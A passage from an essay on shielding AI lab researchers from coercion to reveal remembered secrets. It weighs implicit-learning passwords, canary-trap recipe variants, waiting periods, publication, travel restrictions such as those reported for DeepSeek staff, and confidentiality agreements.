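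The volunteers had a faint conscious sense of the sequence. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated its familiarity at 6.5 on average, compared with 5.15 for new sequences. People in experiments of this kind often gain some conscious knowledge, as *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* points out. However, finding a sequence vaguely familiar is much easier than reciting its 30 keystrokes. Bojinov and colleagues also tried an attack in which trained people played short fragments, but their performance did not reliably reveal pieces of the password.

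Questioning therefore can't extract the password, because the person can't reveal it even if she wants to. But a coercer could send her to work and make her log in herself. The design assumes that the attacker takes the test on his own, while a guard checks that nobody uses electronic help. The server must also store the sequence, so a hacker could steal it from there. And the researcher would still have to persuade the coercer that she can't tell him.

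A research idea can't be stored this way. The password works because its owner never has to understand it. She only has to react slightly better to one sequence than to others, and the server, which already stores the sequence, checks whether she does. A researcher has to understand an idea well enough to compare it with alternatives, discuss it with colleagues and turn it into code, so she can also explain it to a coercer.

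The game would be a poor way to store even a plain list of settings. At 38 bits a session, learning the earlier recipe of 300 ten-bit settings would take about 79 sessions, or roughly 40 to 60 hours. Afterwards, she couldn't recall the settings. The game could only be used to check whether a recipe supplied by someone else was the one she had practised.

A researcher's tacit skill is more like the password, but a coercer who holds her long enough can make her use it for him.

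### Recipes with planted differences

RAND's benchmark for ISL4 includes the canary trap, a technique from espionage. The company gives people slightly different versions of a recipe or document and watches for one of them to appear outside. The differences are part of the contents, so unlike a hidden mark in a file, they can survive when someone describes the material from memory.

Suppose eight people know a recipe with ten settings, each with two equally good values. The company gives each person a different one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A rival that chose its values at random would have an 8/1,024, or 0.8 percent, chance of matching one of the eight versions. An exact match is therefore good evidence of a leak, and it points to the person who was given that version.

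People forget numbers, though. If the company allows for up to two mistakes, each person's version matches 1 + 10 + 45, or 56, combinations. The chance of accusing somebody by accident is then as high as 44 percent. Settings that make no difference are also the ones a researcher is least likely to remember and the rival is most likely to change. The company also has to see the rival's recipe, which a developer that publishes technical reports might reveal but a military laboratory probably wouldn't.

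The differences can also damage honest research if the values turn out not to be equally good. Two colleagues may run what they think is the same experiment, get different results and spend a week looking for a bug. The company could have its software substitute the right values whenever a job runs, but its researchers would then draw conclusions about settings they weren't using. Once they found out, they might stop trusting the company's documents altogether.

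A company could go further and give most people a version of the method that doesn't work. This would protect the secret even if a researcher with the false version told a coercer everything she knew, but it would be very dangerous for her. When the coercer's engineers tested the method and it failed, he would conclude that she had lied. She couldn't correct the mistake, because she wouldn't know there was one. If he had heard that the company used false versions, he might believe her, but he would then have a reason to threaten a second employee and compare their accounts.

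A marked version that works doesn't expose the researcher to this danger, but it gives the rival a working recipe. Its main use is to alert the company to an interrogation that the researcher was too frightened to report. When a marked version turns up, the company should first consider whether the researcher it was given to is a victim, because if she expects to be treated as a thief, she has a reason to help the coercer hide where he got the recipe.

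### Waiting for knowledge to age

If an insight loses half its value every h months, the fraction left after t months is 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of six months, a quarter of the value remains after a year's wait.

| Half-life of the insight | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
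| 24 months | 92% | 84% | 71% |

These half-lives are assumptions, and real insights lose value less smoothly. A method may keep nearly all its value until a competitor publishes it. Knowledge of failed experiments probably belongs near the bottom of the table.

Waiting before travel works only if the researcher learns nothing new in the meantime. If she keeps working and learns at a steady rate, new knowledge replaces what goes out of date. With a half-life of six months, the value of what she knows settles at about 8.7 months' worth of fresh learning (6/ln 2), however long she waits. A one-year waiting period would therefore require a year away from secret work, which few researchers or companies would accept for a two-week visit to her parents.

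Waiting periods make more sense when a researcher leaves the company or moves to another group. Epoch AI estimated a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year, so a year's paid leave is cheap compared with a secret worth $100 million, though the company also loses her work. In California, the company would probably have to persuade her to wait rather than forbid her to join a competitor.

The wait can be risky for her because she still knows most of what she knew but no longer has a security team to call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an adversary may extort former employees. If the company wants her to wait for its benefit, it should keep protecting her and her family during that time. Also, old knowledge makes her safer only if the coercer realises that it is old and his client is advanced enough not to want it.

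RAND's ISL4 benchmark also includes compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, because a stand-in may notice misuse that the usual person was hiding. But rotation can make coercion easier, because the stand-in has to learn the job. If three people take turns, a coercer has three possible sources instead of one, unless each person's knowledge goes out of date before the next turn.

### Publishing the insight

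Once a company has published a method in full, nobody needs to threaten a researcher to get it. Publication passes both tests better than any other measure, but it also gives the method to every competitor.

The commercial cost of a leak is rarely enough to justify publishing a method. A leak to one rival normally costs the company no more than giving the method to all of them, and the leak may never happen. The company needs another benefit from publishing, such as safer staff, outsiders' improvements to the method, or recruits who want to publish their work. An exception is a company that would rather everyone had the method than have one hostile state hold it in secret.

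These benefits are most likely to outweigh the loss of the lead when little of it remains. If competitors are about to find the method anyway, the company gives up only a few weeks of its lead, and everyone who knows the method stops being a target for it. If it still had a two-year lead, the company would do better to spend money protecting those people.

Publishing a method makes sense only if the method wouldn't help somebody do serious harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share, but they suggest that techniques for improving finished models may need particular care. Such techniques are often cheap, so a small group could apply them to a model it had downloaded for free. Publishing one could help people who would never have managed to coerce a researcher. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that governments and developers may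 need to restrict the publication of high-risk secrets. If they do, the people who remember those secrets will need other protection.

A paper that explains a method but leaves out the settings could put researchers at greater risk. A coercer would learn from the paper that the method works, and from its author list whom to target for the settings. A company that publishes to protect its staff should therefore include the practical details.

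### Travel limits and housing

If a company can't make a researcher's knowledge less valuable, it can try to keep her away from anyone who wants it. RAND's rules on travel, relationships and housing at the top two levels, ISL4 and ISL5, do this. Staff need approval for foreign trips at ISL4, and the company may ban some trips at ISL5. Staff must also report certain relationships, including any that somebody could use to coerce them. Living on site limits unsupervised contact and makes staff easier to protect.

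These rules would have prevented the stranger from questioning the engineer at her parents' home. But they don't reduce what she knows, and he could still threaten her by sending a photograph of her parents' front door. If she lived on site and the company monitored her calls, she might be unable to give him what he wanted, and he could harm her parents as a result.

China reportedly restricts its own AI researchers in this way. DeepSeek's staff began surrendering their passports in March 2025, soon after R1's release, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property,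 and that the US might detain executives as bargaining chips.

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that the restrictions also covered private companies such as Alibaba. According to Nusca's summary of that report, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), people doing "advanced AI work" that the government considers strategically important now need official approval to go abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that, since 1 July 2026, new rules on outbound investment have also restricted companies from sending technical staff abroad, or giving technical guidance across borders, in connection with prohibited exports.

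These measures suggest that the Chinese government takes the risk from remembered knowledge seriously. They don't show that coercion is its main worry, because they also make it harder for researchers to emigrate or take a job with a foreign competitor. The restrictions may protect a researcher from interrogation abroad, but without a passport she can't escape a threat from her own government.

Travel limits are hardest on people with family abroad. A researcher whose parents live nearby may lose a holiday, but one whose parents live abroad might not see them for years, even if one of them were dying. She would bear this burden because of a crime someone else might commit against her family. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists personnel security for a workforce with so many international ties as an open question. Strict rules can also make coercion easier. If people can lose their jobs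 for disclosing a relative abroad, some will hide the relative, and a coercer who finds out can threaten to report them to their employer.

A company can take on part of the burden by paying for parents to visit, arranging meetings in a safer country, or helping relatives who want to move. Only moving takes relatives out of the coercer's reach permanently, and they may not want to leave. The company could also base its travel rules on what a person knows instead of where she was born. A researcher who knows only published methods would then be free to go home.

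### Confidentiality agreements under threat

A confidentiality agreement protects a secret by making disclosure expensive. If a researcher who sells a method has a 30 percent chance of having to pay $5 million, her expected cost is $1.5 million, which is more than she would gain from a $1 million bribe. But the agreement has little influence on a researcher whose parents are in danger.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat these agreements as a complement to technical controls. An agreement can also do harm when a researcher is coerced. Once she has talked, reporting the threat means admitting that she broke her contract, so the penalty may deter her from telling her employer.

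The company could promise in writing not to sue or dismiss any researcher who reports a forced disclosure promptly, say within two days of reaching safety. From ISL2 upward, RAND's benchmark already includes protection from reprisals for staff who report security concerns, and the company could state that this covers people who have revealed secrets under threat. It couldn't promise that prosecutors wouldn't bring charges, so it should offer the researcher an independent lawyer.

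With a prompt report, the company would know what it had lost and could warn her colleagues, though it couldn't recover the method. It could also try to get help to her parents. If the coercer works for the government of the country where her parents live, the local police may be no use, and the company would need a plan for getting them out of the country.
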